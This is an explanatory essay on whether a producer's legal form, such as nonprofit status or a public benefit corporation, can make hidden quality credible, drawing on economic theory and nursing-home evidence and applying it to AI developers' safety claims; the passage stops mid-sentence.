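# Can an AI developer's organizational form make its safety claims credible?

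## What does it mean to trust a producer because of its legal form?

A company's legal form determines who may take its profits and who appoints the people who run it. Economists have argued for about fifty years that the form can also matter to customers, because buyers who cannot judge what they are paying for may do better to trust a producer whose managers cannot pocket the profits. They first applied this argument to charities, hospitals and nursing homes. It has recently been applied to artificial intelligence (AI) because two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose unusual legal structures and make safety claims that the public cannot check.

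The problem is easiest to see in a nursing home. Suppose a woman is choosing one for her mother, who has advanced dementia. On a visit she can look at the rooms, ask the price and time the drive. After her mother has lived there a month, she will also know whether the staff return her calls, whether the bill matches the quote and whether the Sunday lunch is any good. She still won't know what happens at night. Her mother may wait ten minutes for help or two hours, and can't tell her which. A bruise could come from rough handling or a fall, and a decline over the winter could come from the dementia or from neglect.

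### Goods that buyers cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Clothes are the usual example of a search good, and wine of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Most purchases mix the three. The daughter can inspect the rooms and sample the lunch, but she has to take the night care on trust.

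*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists use the term "credence goods" for two different situations. In the first, a driver whose car runs again after a repair can see the result but cannot tell whether the car needed a new engine or a small adjustment. In the second, which is closer to night care, someone who buys dolphin-friendly tuna knows exactly what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it.

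The difference between wine and night care matters because sellers are ordinarily kept honest by buyers finding out when they have been cheated. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studied markets in which no court enforces promises and customers can only respond by no longer buying. That works for the taste of a hamburger, but much less well where a cheated customer never learns of the cheating, and sellers do seem to take advantage. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It also cites a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

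Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested possible remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Letting sellers build a reputation, by making them recognizable to past buyers, had little effect on efficiency, although reputation had helped in earlier experiments on experience goods. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied less than the buyer needed. Liability, a rule obliging the seller to supply sufficient quality, made a large difference.

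That result offers the daughter only limited comfort. The experimenters imposed liability by removing the seller's option to undersupply, but a court has to impose it after the fact and needs somebody who can show that the care fell short. The daughter also has less information than the buyers in the laboratory, who learned from their own payoffs whether the seller had solved their problem, and reputation helped even those buyers little.

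She can see how the home is organized. In 1985, 69% of American nursing home residents lived in for-profit homes, 23% in nonprofit homes and 8% in public ones (Hansmann 1996, *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*). So families had a choice of forms, at least in the aggregate. Should they have inferred anything from a home's form?

### Who gets the profits, and who picks the directors

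For this purpose, we can classify legal forms by who may receive the profits and who chooses the directors.

| Form | Who may receive the profits | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Donative nonprofit (lives mainly on gifts) | Nobody who controls it | Usually the sitting board |
| Commercial nonprofit (lives mainly on the prices it charges) | Nobody who controls it | Usually the sitting board |
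| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders, unless the charter gives seats to someone else |
| Enterprise foundation (a nonprofit that controls a company) | The company's shareholders, including the foundation; nobody who controls the foundation | The foundation's board picks its own successors and controls the company |

A nonprofit is an organization that the law forbids to pay its net earnings to the people who control it, such as its members, directors or officers. Hansmann calls this the nondistribution constraint. Despite the name, a nonprofit may earn a profit, and many do. It may pay the people who control it reasonable salaries, and any surplus goes back into the work. The constraint applies to Oxfam, which is funded by donations, and also to a nonprofit nursing home that is funded by fees and otherwise looks much like a for-profit one.

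A nonprofit also has no shareholders, which is a reason to trust it less. Shareholders watch managers because their own money is at stake. Hwang and Lund (2025) observe in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that in a nonprofit this job officially falls to state attorneys general, who generally lack the resources and the incentive to do it carefully. Nonprofit managers have less to gain from shortchanging customers, but fewer people would notice if they were lazy or wasteful.

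A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. A plain PBC is less like a charity than its name suggests, because it can pay dividends and its shareholders elect the board, as in any investor-owned company. The difference is the directors' duty, and how much that duty matters depends on who can enforce it.

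Enterprise foundations are less familiar in the United States than in northern Europe. The Carlsberg Foundation holds the controlling interest in the brewer and spends its dividends on basic research. Foundations also own Rolex and IKEA. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that Denmark has about 1,400 such foundations, which account for more than 70% of the country's stock market value. Customers can judge a beer by drinking it, so firms must sometimes choose this structure for reasons other than reassuring customers. An unusual structure alone is therefore not evidence that a firm is trying to show it can be trusted.

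A legal form can also limit investors' control without barring them from profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so investors may share in its profits, but a body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of its directors. Hwang and Lund still count it as an enterprise foundation. That label fits how the company chooses directors better than it fits where the profits go, and the original argument about nursing homes concerned profits.

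### What a form reveals and what it changes

If nonprofit homes do give better night care, there are two possible explanations. Perhaps people who start nonprofits care more about residents than about money, in which case the form reveals what sort of people run the home. Or perhaps the people are much the same everywhere, and the form changes what a manager does, because she leaves the night shift alone when she cannot take home the savings from cutting it.

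Economists call a choice a signal if it reveals what a producer is already like, and a commitment if it changes how the producer will behave. A similar question arises about why employers pay graduates more. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give two possible explanations. School may make people more productive, or it may only show that they already were.

The showing version comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He imagines an employer choosing among applicants, some worth 1 to the employer and the others worth 2. The employer can see how much schooling each applicant has had, but not which group they belong to. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half, counting effort as well as money.

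If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on schooling to gain 1 in wages, so she doesn't get it. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, so she does. This makes the employer's guess that schooling identifies the more productive workers come true. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1, everyone would get the schooling, and above 2, nobody would.

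A signal works only if a bad producer would lose more than it gained by copying it, while a good producer would still benefit from sending it. A promise in a brochure doesn't meet this condition, because a negligent care home can print "we treat every resident like family" for the same money as a good one. If families believed the line, every home would use it, and families could soon no longer use it to distinguish good homes from negligent ones.

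Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and useless for others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one ability but not for people with another. This is a problem when the "worker" is a nursing home. Giving up the right to profits is easier for a founder who cares little about money, but knowing how to prevent bedsores doesn't make it any easier. If the nonprofit form signals anything, it is more likely to signal motive than skill, and a daughter choosing a home for her parent needs to know about both.

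Spence's employer also learns, some time after hiring, what each worker can do, and it revises its beliefs if schooling turns out to be a poor guide. A buyer of a credence good gets little or no such correction. Families could believe for decades that nonprofit homes are kinder, or that they are not, without their own experience showing whether they are right.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why an entrepreneur would choose to start a not-for-profit firm, and Hwang and Lund describe their model as one in which the form is a bonding mechanism, a way for founders to bind themselves. A founder who cares about money as much as most people do, but gives up the right to the profits, has less to gain from later cutting night-shift staff. Customers who understand this have a reason to trust her that does not depend on her good character.

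The difference between a signal and a commitment would show if a law turned every for-profit home into a nonprofit and left the same managers in charge. If nonprofit status were only a signal, care would stay the same, and families could no longer learn anything from the status, since every home would have it. If it were a commitment, care in the converted homes should improve. In practice, a founder's choice of form may be both, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

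A commitment is also less credible if it is easy to abandon. In January 2025, an Oxford Law Blogs (2025) summary of Hwang and Lund's work listed nonprofit enterprises, including Novo Nordisk, most hospitals and universities, Anthropic, and "OpenAI (for now)". OpenAI had announced the previous autumn that it would move to a for-profit structure. Anyone who had trusted the company because of its legal form had to ask how much that form had ever constrained it.

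### From nursing homes to AI developers

Somebody who uses a chatbot to write code can judge the code by running it, so that part of the product is an experience good. The same user cannot tell whether the developer tested the system for dangerous abilities as thoroughly as it reports, or whether it would hold back a profitable release if the tests went badly. These are credence qualities, and if the developer falls short on them, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought anything. One important difference from the nursing home is that the home's manager knows how many aides worked last night, whereas an AI developer may not know how its own system will behave, and no legal form can give it that knowledge.

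Legal form might still bear on motive, and the developers have drawn attention to their own forms. Former OpenAI employees worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Hwang and Lund, the founders chose its structure with safety in mind, and the trustees have a duty to advance the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn, assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, and warned investors that it had no obligation to make a profit for them. By presenting themselves this way, the developers invite outsiders to trust them because of their legal form, as the daughter does when she picks the nonprofit home.

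Whether they should accept depends on two tests. The first is whether a producer behaves differently under this legal form than the same people would without it. Hansmann himself thought the case for the nonprofit form was strong where donors pay for services they never see, but in 1996 he judged that commercial nonprofits in health care, education and similar services probably gave no significantly higher quality than for-profit firms charging similar prices. AI developers sell what they make, so they are more like nonprofit hospitals than donor-funded charities such as Oxfam.

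The other test is whether outsiders can rely on the form, which requires telling a structure that binds a producer from one that a careless producer has adopted for show. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that they can't, because some untrustworthy producers can adopt the nonprofit form even more easily than trustworthy ones. A structure can pass either test and fail the other. A charter might hold a home's managers to decent care even though families can't tell it from an empty one. Or nonprofit status might reliably indicate kind founders who would have run a for-profit home just as well.

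## How is a bar on paying out profits supposed to protect quality?

The argument began with the economist Kenneth Arrow (1963), who asked in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* why the medical industry differed so much from the competitive markets of economic theory. He traced the differences to uncertainty, since people cannot foresee when they will fall ill and often cannot tell whether a treatment will work. Fifty years later, he told the magazine Proto (2013) that newspaper advertising by hospitals was fairly new. In his original article, he had interpreted the earlier reluctance to act commercially as a signal to patients: "We're not out to get you; we have obligations to you." Patients could infer that a hospital would not overtreat them to fill its idle time.

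The patients Arrow described relied on a custom that any hospital could drop when it became inconvenient. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Henry Hansmann argued that a legal rule could instead reassure buyers who knew nothing about a producer's character. This rule, the nondistribution constraint, bars an organization from paying profits to the people who control it.

### Hansmann's argument

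Suppose a daughter pays a nursing home for two aides on the night shift but can't check whether both turn up. The owner of a for-profit home could send one aide away and keep the $40,000 a year he saves. The manager of a nonprofit home could make the same cut, but the law lets her take only a reasonable salary, so the money would stay in the home. She might spend it on a nicer office, but most people would rather have the cash. The manager therefore has less reason to make the cut, and the daughter can be more confident that both aides are there.

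Hansmann calls the daughter's predicament contract failure. An ordinary contract with the home gives her no adequate way to make sure she gets what she is paying for. This explanation doesn't require the nonprofit manager to be kinder than the for-profit owner, as long as the manager is less able to profit from treating residents badly.

Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, gives three kinds of example. The clearest is relief for distant strangers. He imagines a profit-seeking version of the charity CARE that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for every ten dollars it receives. Because the donor will never meet the children, the owners could send less milk, or none, and keep the difference. The second kind is services that many people share, such as listener-supported radio and heart research. A contributor to the radio station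 can hear the programs but cannot tell whether her money paid for any of them. The third is nursing care, day care, education and hospital care. Customers receive something themselves, but they may be too ill to judge it or lack the knowledge, so they have to leave a great deal to the supplier's discretion.

The bar protects these people only to the extent that it keeps the manager from taking the money. She could still pay herself an inflated salary, have the home buy its linen from her own company at a high price, or close the home and keep its assets. Hansmann wanted the law to prevent all of this and to let customers as well as donors sue.

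Hansmann also conceded that the nonprofit form has drawbacks. A nonprofit cannot sell shares that give investors both profits and control, so it has to grow on gifts, loans and its own past surpluses. A nonprofit home with a long waiting list may be unable to pay for a second wing, while a for-profit rival can raise the money from investors. Managers also have less incentive to be efficient. A manager who can't pocket the savings from leaving an aide's job unfilled can't pocket the savings from a cheaper laundry contract either, so she may not bother to look for one. Hansmann's case for the nonprofit form therefore covers only services where the danger of being cheated outweighs these drawbacks.

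### A founder's choice in numbers

Hansmann explains why customers might prefer a nonprofit, but that leaves open why a founder who likes money would start one and give up the right to the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer's *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) argues that customers may pay her enough extra to make it worthwhile. A simplified version of their model shows how.

A founder chooses a legal form, sells her service to buyers who pay in advance, and then chooses its quality, q. Providing quality q costs her q²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. No court can verify q, but she cares about quality herself and values each unit of it at b. In a for-profit firm, a dollar of surplus is worth 1 to her. In a nonprofit, she can take the surplus only as workplace benefits such as longer vacations or better offices, so a dollar of it is worth d, which is less than 1.

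Once the buyers have paid, the price is fixed, so the founder weighs only the cost of quality against the satisfaction it gives her, which is b per unit. At quality q, a little more quality costs q per unit. A for-profit founder counts that full cost and stops where q = b. A nonprofit founder counts only the fraction d of it, because any money she saved by lowering quality would be worth only that fraction to her. She therefore stops where d × q = b, at quality b/d.

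Let b be 1 and d be 0.5, and suppose buyers pay 3 for each unit of quality they expect. They know the founder's situation and predict her choice correctly.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 |
| Price buyers pay | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of providing the quality | 0.5 | 2 |
| Surplus | 2.5 | 4 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | 2.5 | 2 |
| What the quality is worth to the founder | 1 | 2 |
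| Founder's payoff | 3.5 | 4 |

The founder prefers the nonprofit because buyers will pay it twice as much, even though she loses half the value of every dollar of surplus there.

The founder could not do better still by staying for-profit and promising a quality of 2, because she would gain by breaking the promise. If buyers believed her, they would pay 6. Keeping the promise would then give her 6 – 2 + 2 = 6, but delivering a quality of 1 would give her 6 – 0.5 + 1 = 6.5. Buyers who can work this out will offer only 3. A nonprofit founder who has collected 6 gets 4 from delivering a quality of 2 and only 3.75 from delivering 1, so she has no reason to break the promise.

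Suppose an inspector could hold the for-profit founder to a quality of 2. Her payoff would be 6, compared with the 4 she gets from the nonprofit, and buyers would get the same quality at the same price. In this model, the nonprofit form substitutes for a check that nobody can carry out, and it leaves the founder with less than she would get if the check were possible. Glaeser and Shleifer mention the diamond trade, where sellers have little need of the nonprofit form because the Gemological Institute of America can certify the stones. The institute itself is a nonprofit, presumably in part to assure buyers that the sellers have not corrupted it.

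The constraint only strengthens a concern for quality that the founder already has. If she has none (b = 0), she gains nothing from quality under either form, so she provides none, and buyers who foresee this pay nothing. Making money less valuable to her doesn't help, because she has nothing to weigh against it. With b = 0.1, the nonprofit form still doubles quality, but only from 0.1 to 0.2.

Glaeser and Shleifer let this motive, b, stand for either altruism or a loss of reputation that does not show up in the firm's profits, and they stress that an entirely selfish founder might choose the nonprofit form for the higher price. They also differ from Hansmann on the underlying problem, because they think that in many cases the customer knows quality is poor but cannot prove it. A daughter may realize that a home is sedating her mother because sedatives are cheaper than staff, and still have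 no case that a court could decide. She can tell her friends, however, and the home's reputation will suffer. If she never finds out, concern for its reputation gives the home little reason to do better, so most of b has to come from the founder's conscience.

Albert Choi's model extends the analysis of the selfish founder by adding the market penalties that customers can impose when quality disappoints them (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations*, 2014). According to Hwang and Lund, the bar on paying out profits shortens the punishment that a nonprofit faces, which makes the nonprofit form attractive to people who care only about profit. So repeated dealing can give even a selfish founder a reason to maintain quality, but only for services whose quality customers eventually discover.

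The protection also depends on d staying low. If a founder can pay herself so much that a dollar of surplus is worth 90 cents to her, quality in the example rises only from 1 to about 1.11. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this is why so many schools and hospitals have ties to religious orders that restrict consumption, and why nonprofits often fill their boards with donors, who don't want their gifts spent on the director's office. A founder who could collect the nonprofit price and then convert to a for-profit would escape the constraint altogether. Glaeser and Shleifer knew of such conversions, especially among hospitals, and of some abuses, but judged that American law limited the use of the profits well enough to make nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment".

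High profits make founders less likely to choose the nonprofit form. Suppose the home in the example earns a further surplus of 2 from something that buyers can judge for themselves, such as a good location. The founder's payoff rises from 3.5 to 5.5 if she runs the home for profit, but only from 4 to 5 if she runs it as a nonprofit, because she then values the extra money at half. She now prefers the for-profit form, and quality is 1 instead of 2. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. By the same reasoning, a founder whose nonprofit turns out far more lucrative than she expected has reason to regret her choice.

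A founder who cares twice as much about quality (b = 2) would still choose the nonprofit in that good location, with a payoff of 11 against 10, and would provide a quality of 4. Someone comparing her home with the for-profit one would see a gap of 3 and might attribute all of it to the legal form. But she would have provided a quality of 2 in a for-profit home, so the form accounts for only 2 of the 3, and her greater concern for quality accounts for the other 1. This selection problem affects every comparison between existing nonprofits and existing for-profits.

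Glaeser and Shleifer think the nonprofit form can also signal a founder's character. They remark that Mother Teresa could have run a for-profit and everyone would still have trusted her with the poor. The signal is more useful to founders whose good intentions nobody knows about.

### Donors and customers

Ira Ellman, a law professor who helped draft California's nonprofit code, thought Hansmann had conflated two problems by treating donors and customers as a single class of "patrons". Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, asks what people can check after they have paid. A man who buys a carrot receives it himself, and if he pays a florist to send his wife a rose, he can find out whether it arrived. But a donor to CARE may be quite sure that it feeds hungry people and still have no idea whether anyone ate more because of his gift. Earmarking the gift doesn't solve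 this, because a university can put a donation toward student aid, as the donor asked, and move the money it would otherwise have spent on student aid to something else.

Ellman agrees that a bar on paying out profits helps this donor, for a reason he takes from the economist Estelle James. When donors can't trace the effect of their money, a for-profit manager can keep it and produce nothing extra, while a nonprofit manager has to spend it on something. The donor might have chosen a different use, but will usually prefer this one to a bigger dividend for the firm's owners.

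A mother who pays for day care can see that the nursery has admitted her child, but she may not know whether the care is any good. Ellman thinks the bar on paying out profits does little about that. Rules against self-dealing will catch a manager who steals, but not one who honestly chooses a teaching method that doesn't work or spends the surplus on expensive toys that the children would be better off without.

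In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the founder knows how to produce whatever quality she chooses, so she cannot make an honest mistake. Ellman's manager, however, may not know what good care is. Eldar (2026) argues in *The Organization of Social Enterprise* that nonprofit theory in general has a related gap, because it does not adequately account for hidden information about what beneficiaries need and can do. A well-meaning training charity, for example, can still enroll the wrong people. Removing the reward for cheating does not correct this kind of ignorance.

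Ellman also doubted that parents were as worried as Hansmann supposed. He cited Jamie Newton's San Francisco survey, in which a substantial majority of people buying child care said its quality was very easy or moderately easy to judge. They rated a program's nonprofit or for-profit status last in a list of attributes.

The survey measured how confident parents were, and confident parents can be wrong without ever finding out. Even so, the second finding is a problem for the theory. A founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives up profits in return for a higher price, but parents who ignore whether a nursery is a nonprofit will not pay her more. Ellman saw no reason to expect a nonprofit nursery without donations to spend more on each child, because its staff, rent and equipment cost as much as a for-profit's. Glaeser and Shleifer could reply that parents would pay more to a nursery they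 trusted, but this fails if hardly any parents notice which nurseries are nonprofits.

Ellman thinks worried customers want control, because no contract can cover every decision a nursery makes in a day. Parents would like managers with good judgment and values close to their own, and the surest way to get them is to run the nursery themselves, or at least to elect the people who do. Ellman proposes that the law recognize a separate class of "mutual benefit" nonprofits for this purpose, and require them to earn some minimum share of their revenue from members so that the people voting are customers.

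Hansmann's theory predicts that customers who cannot judge quality will seek out producers that are barred from paying out profits, whereas Ellman's predicts that they will seek out producers that give them a vote and be indifferent to a nonprofit whose board appoints its own successors. Most nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes don't give customers a vote, so Ellman's theory offers those customers no particular reason to trust them. Hansmann moved closer to Ellman's view after his 1980 article, as he came to doubt commercial nonprofits.

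### Purpose in place of shareholders

Foundation-controlled Carlsberg poses the opposite problem, because drinkers can judge the beer. Hwang and Lund collect many such cases, including the candymaker Hershey and the clothing company Patagonia, and argue that contract failure cannot explain them. They add that the theory explains less than it used to even where Hansmann applied it, because applicants to American colleges now have detailed rankings and paid advisers. The college example may be weaker than it looks, since a ranking is a poor guide to how well a particular student will be taught, but Carlsberg and Hershey are harder to reconcile with the theory.

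Hwang and Lund focus on managers instead of customers, and ask why so many nonprofit businesses do well without shareholders to oversee them. Their "purposeful enterprise" theory is that a shared purpose can replace much of that oversight. Managers and staff who agree on what the organization is for need less supervision, and people who believe in the work put more into it. Employees and others with a stake in the purpose can also object when managers stray from it. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, had made a related argument that removing the profit motive lets people pursue aims other than money directly, through a mission.

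In the founder's choice above, Hansmann's legal bar lowers d and a shared purpose raises b, so the theories are less opposed than they first appear. The bar cannot protect quality when the founder has b = 0, and a shared purpose is one possible source of a positive b.

The two accounts still lead to different predictions. If Hwang and Lund are right, nonprofit businesses should appear in industries where customers can judge quality easily, and they do. Two nonprofits under the same legal bar may also behave quite differently if one has a purpose its staff believe in and the other only states one in its charter. Hwang and Lund recommend an authentic and specific purpose. Specificity matters because employees can hardly accuse a manager of betraying a goal that could mean anything. A for-profit with a real purpose should also be able to gain some of the benefits, whereas on Hansmann's account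 they come from the bar itself.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Hwang and Lund describe much of it as anecdotal, and a list of famous foundation-owned companies leaves out the purpose-driven ones that failed. They do cite a 2025 working paper on American hospitals by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, which found that about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year and that the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. A hospital that stays open is valuable to the people nearby, but it may not treat them any better, and a tax exemption would also help it survive.

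Staff can also pursue their own interests. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argues that nonprofits tend to become something like workers' cooperatives because they have no equivalent of shareholders to answer to. He found signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches. The surplus that no owner could take may have gone into things that senior doctors and professors like. He thought these organizations still did their basic jobs reasonably well, mainly because of market competition. If he is right, Hwang and Lund's committed employees will defend patients' interests most reliably when those interests match their own.

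### Subsidies and taxes

A less flattering explanation for the nonprofit form is that it saves money. American nonprofits can often avoid income and property taxes, their donors may be able to deduct gifts, and some government grants are open only to them. An organizer who wanted these advantages would choose the form regardless of whether customers could judge quality or whether she cared about it.

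Glaeser and Shleifer give four reasons to doubt that tax advantages are the main reason nonprofits exist. John Muir founded the Sierra Club in 1892, well before the modern income tax. Most American donors get no significant tax benefit from giving, and in 1994 about 55% of them came from households with incomes below $40,000. People still found nonprofits that don't count as charities, even though these can't receive deductible gifts. Volunteers supply nearly 40% of the sector's labor, although they can't deduct their time.

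These are good answers to the claim that people give to nonprofits for the tax deduction, but much weaker answers to the claim that a hospital funded by patients' fees became a nonprofit to avoid tax on its income and buildings. Ellman, who did not object to such hospitals, thought they would probably choose the form to obtain or keep favorable tax treatment.

If the tax explanation is correct, the share of nonprofits in an industry should rise and fall with the value of the tax breaks and have little to do with how hard the service is to judge. Nonprofits should convert to for-profits when the breaks are no longer worth having. Most importantly for a buyer, a nonprofit and a for-profit that charge the same price should provide the same quality of care.

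Hospital conversions don't settle the question. Glaeser and Shleifer report that a significant number of nonprofit hospitals had become for-profits as managed-care insurers squeezed their revenues. That fits the tax story, because an exemption from tax on profits is worth little to a hospital that has none. Glaeser and Shleifer offer another explanation, that doctors favor nonprofit hospitals for the perks and lose interest when the money for perks runs out. In their main model, however, high profits drive founders toward the for-profit form. Their theory can therefore explain conversion by either rising or falling profits, which makes it difficult to test with evidence from conversions.

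The pattern across professions gives Glaeser and Shleifer more support. Hospitals and universities are often nonprofits, while doctors' practices and vocational schools usually are not. They point out that a patient can change doctors or get a second opinion far more easily than she can change hospitals halfway through a stay. But they also note that hospitals and universities receive donations, so the same pattern could also support Ellman's account.

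Comparing quality directly may not settle which account is right. Glaeser and Shleifer explain in a footnote that where the two forms compete, they expect nonprofits to be better only in ways that a customer could not write into a contract and prove in court, and a researcher may not be able to measure those either. They suggest that this is why some studies of hospitals had found no difference in observable quality, but the studies would also have found no difference if the form had no effect. A fair test has to measure something that owners can save money on and families rarely see, such as how many residents a nursing home sedates.

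## Do nonprofit nursing homes give better care?

If a ban on paying out profits protects customers anywhere, it should protect them in nursing homes. Many residents are too frail or confused to complain, and moving to another home can itself harm them. Wages for nurses and aides are a home's largest cost, so an owner can save a lot of money by spending less on them, and families rarely see these cuts. American nonprofit and for-profit homes are also easier to compare because they answer to the same inspectors and get most of their income from the same government programs.

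### The raw comparison

In 2009, Comondore and colleagues combined 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the results. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant difference favored the nonprofit homes, while in three, every such difference favored the for-profit homes. The rest gave mixed results or found no significant difference. Pooling the studies produced the following ratios, where 1 means no difference.

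| Measure | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or quality of staffing | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Deficiencies found by inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

Nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better staff and somewhat fewer pressure ulcers, the wounds that develop when staff don't turn a bedridden patient often enough. Comondore and colleagues estimated that if nonprofits ran every American home, residents would have about 7,000 fewer ulcers. The differences in restraint use and deficiencies could be due to chance. The lack of a clear difference in restraint use counts slightly against Hansmann's theory, because tying a resident to a chair saves staff time and families may never learn of it.

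Even the clear gaps in care between nonprofit and for-profit homes don't show that ownership causes them, because the two kinds of home may serve different people. Homes are also paid much more for some residents than for others. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) puts the daily payment at roughly $515 from Medicare, which covers short rehabilitation stays for people over 65, and $209 from Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. A home full of Medicaid residents has less to spend on each of them, whoever owns it. Homes in poor areas may also struggle to hire nurses.

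Differences in residents' health could bias the comparison in either direction. Nonprofits would look better than they are if healthier people chose them, and worse if the sickest people did, perhaps because the sickest have the most to lose from poor care. Homes also report many of the figures themselves, and a home that checks its residents carefully for ulcers can look worse because it finds more of them.

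Following the same home as its ownership changes avoids some of these problems. Ronald and colleagues cite American and Swedish research in which homes got worse on some measures after becoming for-profit. Homes that went from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved, but they had started to improve before the change. Whatever was already making them better, such as a new manager, may also have led them to convert. Studying conversions therefore comes close to isolating the effect of a home's legal form, but doesn't fully do so.

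### Distance in place of a coin toss

Ideally, researchers would assign residents to nursing homes at random. Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) used where people live as a substitute. Families strongly prefer a nursing home nearby, so a woman who lives two kilometers from a nonprofit home and seven from a for-profit one is more likely to enter the nonprofit than a similar woman for whom the distances are reversed. Since neither woman chose where to live based on these distances, they work like random assignment.

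Grabowski and colleagues studied patients who entered a nursing home between January 2004 and June 2005 for care after a hospital stay. Those in nonprofit homes had fewer hospitalizations within 30 days and greater improvement in mobility, pain and functioning. These results come from an analysis that used distance as an instrumental variable. For each patient, the researchers subtracted the distance to the nearest for-profit home from the distance to the nearest nonprofit. They used the difference to predict which type of home the patient would enter, and then tested whether patients whose location made a nonprofit more likely did better.

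The same team's *Effect of nursing home ownership on hospitalization of long-stay residents* (Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to 278,848 people who stayed for months in 13,874 homes. We can illustrate the method with their figures by dividing the residents into two equal groups, according to how close they lived to a nonprofit home. Of every 1,000 people who lived relatively close to one, 407 entered a nonprofit, compared with 162 in the other group. If the first group had seven fewer hospitalizations per 1,000, and the groups were otherwise alike, the extra 245 people in nonprofit homes must account for all seven. A nonprofit home would then have lowered each person's risk by 7/245, or about 2.9 percentage points. Hirth and colleagues got almost exactly that figure when they split the residents this way and adjusted for age, illness and other differences.

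The main estimates use the exact distances. Over 90 days, 17.9% of residents went to the hospital, and living in a nonprofit home lowered the chance by 3.1 percentage points. Over 180 days, 27.8% went, and the reduction was 4.9 points. An ordinary comparison of the two kinds of home, without the distances, gave reductions of only 1.9 and 3.0 points. Chance could explain the difference between the two sets of estimates, or sicker people may tend to choose nonprofits, which would make the ordinary comparison understate the benefit.

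These results assume that distance affects hospitalization only by changing the type of home people enter. By the arithmetic above, if people who live near nonprofits were healthier in some unrecorded way, and this alone led to seven fewer hospitalizations per 1,000 people, the result would be the same even if the type of home had no effect.

Hirth and colleagues found the two groups very similar in age, race and most illnesses, though the small differences tend to favor the people near nonprofits. About 16.4% of them had congestive heart failure, compared with 17.7% of the others, and slightly fewer qualified for Medicaid. The estimates adjust for both differences, but an unrecorded one could also favor the people near nonprofits. Comparing people within the same hospital region, which should remove many local differences, barely changed the results.

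They also looked at 4,999 people who entered a home more than 100 kilometers from their old address, perhaps to be near a daughter. Homes near the old address should not affect these people's choices, and they hardly did. This makes it unlikely that people who prefer nonprofits tend to live near them. It is weaker evidence on whether people who live near nonprofits are healthier.

Fewer hospital trips can be good for frail residents, who may pick up infections, fall or become delirious in hospital. But a neglectful home might also send fewer residents because nobody notices that they are ill. If neglect explained the fewer trips, we would expect more residents to die without reaching a hospital, and Hirth and colleagues found no significant difference in such deaths.

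They then separated hospitalizations that good early care can often prevent from the rest. If nonprofit homes were better at catching illness early, the preventable ones should have fallen most. In the distance estimates, the preventable ones didn't fall, and the entire reduction came from the others. Hirth and colleagues concluded that nonprofits are probably more willing or able to treat sick residents themselves, although they found the pattern puzzling and noted that experts disagree widely about which hospitalizations are preventable. Treating residents in the home is costly, so a for-profit owner may be quicker to send them to the hospital. That fits Hansmann's argument, but it doesn't show that residents get more attention at night, and the 2013 findings on pain and mobility are closer to what a daughter wants to know.

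Distance can make the residents comparable, but nonprofit and for-profit homes may still attract different founders and managers. Tax breaks and donations may also pay for some of the extra care. The daughter doesn't need to separate these explanations to choose a home, but until they are separated, the effect of the bar on profits itself remains unclear.

### Residents whom nobody visits

Hansmann's theory predicts that nonprofit homes will give better care on average, and that their advantage will be greatest where families can see the least. Chou (2002), in *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care*, tested this by using family visits as a proxy for how much a family knows. Residents without visitors may do worse in any home, so the test is whether the gap between for-profit and nonprofit homes is larger for them. Chou found that differences between the two kinds of home emerge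 when families lack information about care.

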